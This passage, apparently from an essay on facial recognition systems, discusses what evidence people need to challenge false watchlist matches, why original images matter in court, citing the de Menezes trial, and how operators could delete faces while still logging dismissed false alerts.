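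The man needs less evidence, because he can compare his own face with the shoplifter's photograph on the watchlist. If the shop has logged which entry triggered the alert and when, and accepts that he was the customer the guard ejected, he may be able to prove the mistake without the picture taken at the door. He will need that picture if the shop disputes either point, or if he wants to show that the software was faulty.

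When an image does matter, it has to be the original. At the trial over de Menezes's death, the defence produced a composite picture of him and the suspect to show how alike they looked. According to Neyland and Coopmans, the prosecution accused the defence of stretching or resizing the composite, and compared it with the original police photograph. If the police had kept only the composite, the court would have had much less to test it against.

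A shop or a police force can do all of this without keeping pictures of everyone who walks past. It can immediately delete the faces that don't match, and store those that led to action so that staff can open them only for a complaint or an audit.

False alerts are easier to lose from the record when somebody dismisses them. In the system Neyland studied, an operator who recognised floor glare would mark the alert irrelevant, and the system was designed to delete irrelevant data every 24 hours. This protects privacy but also removes evidence of how often the software is wrong. The organisation running such a system could delete the pictures but keep a count of dismissed alerts by camera, time and software version. An engineer could then see, for example, that one camera raised a false alarm every sunny afternoon.
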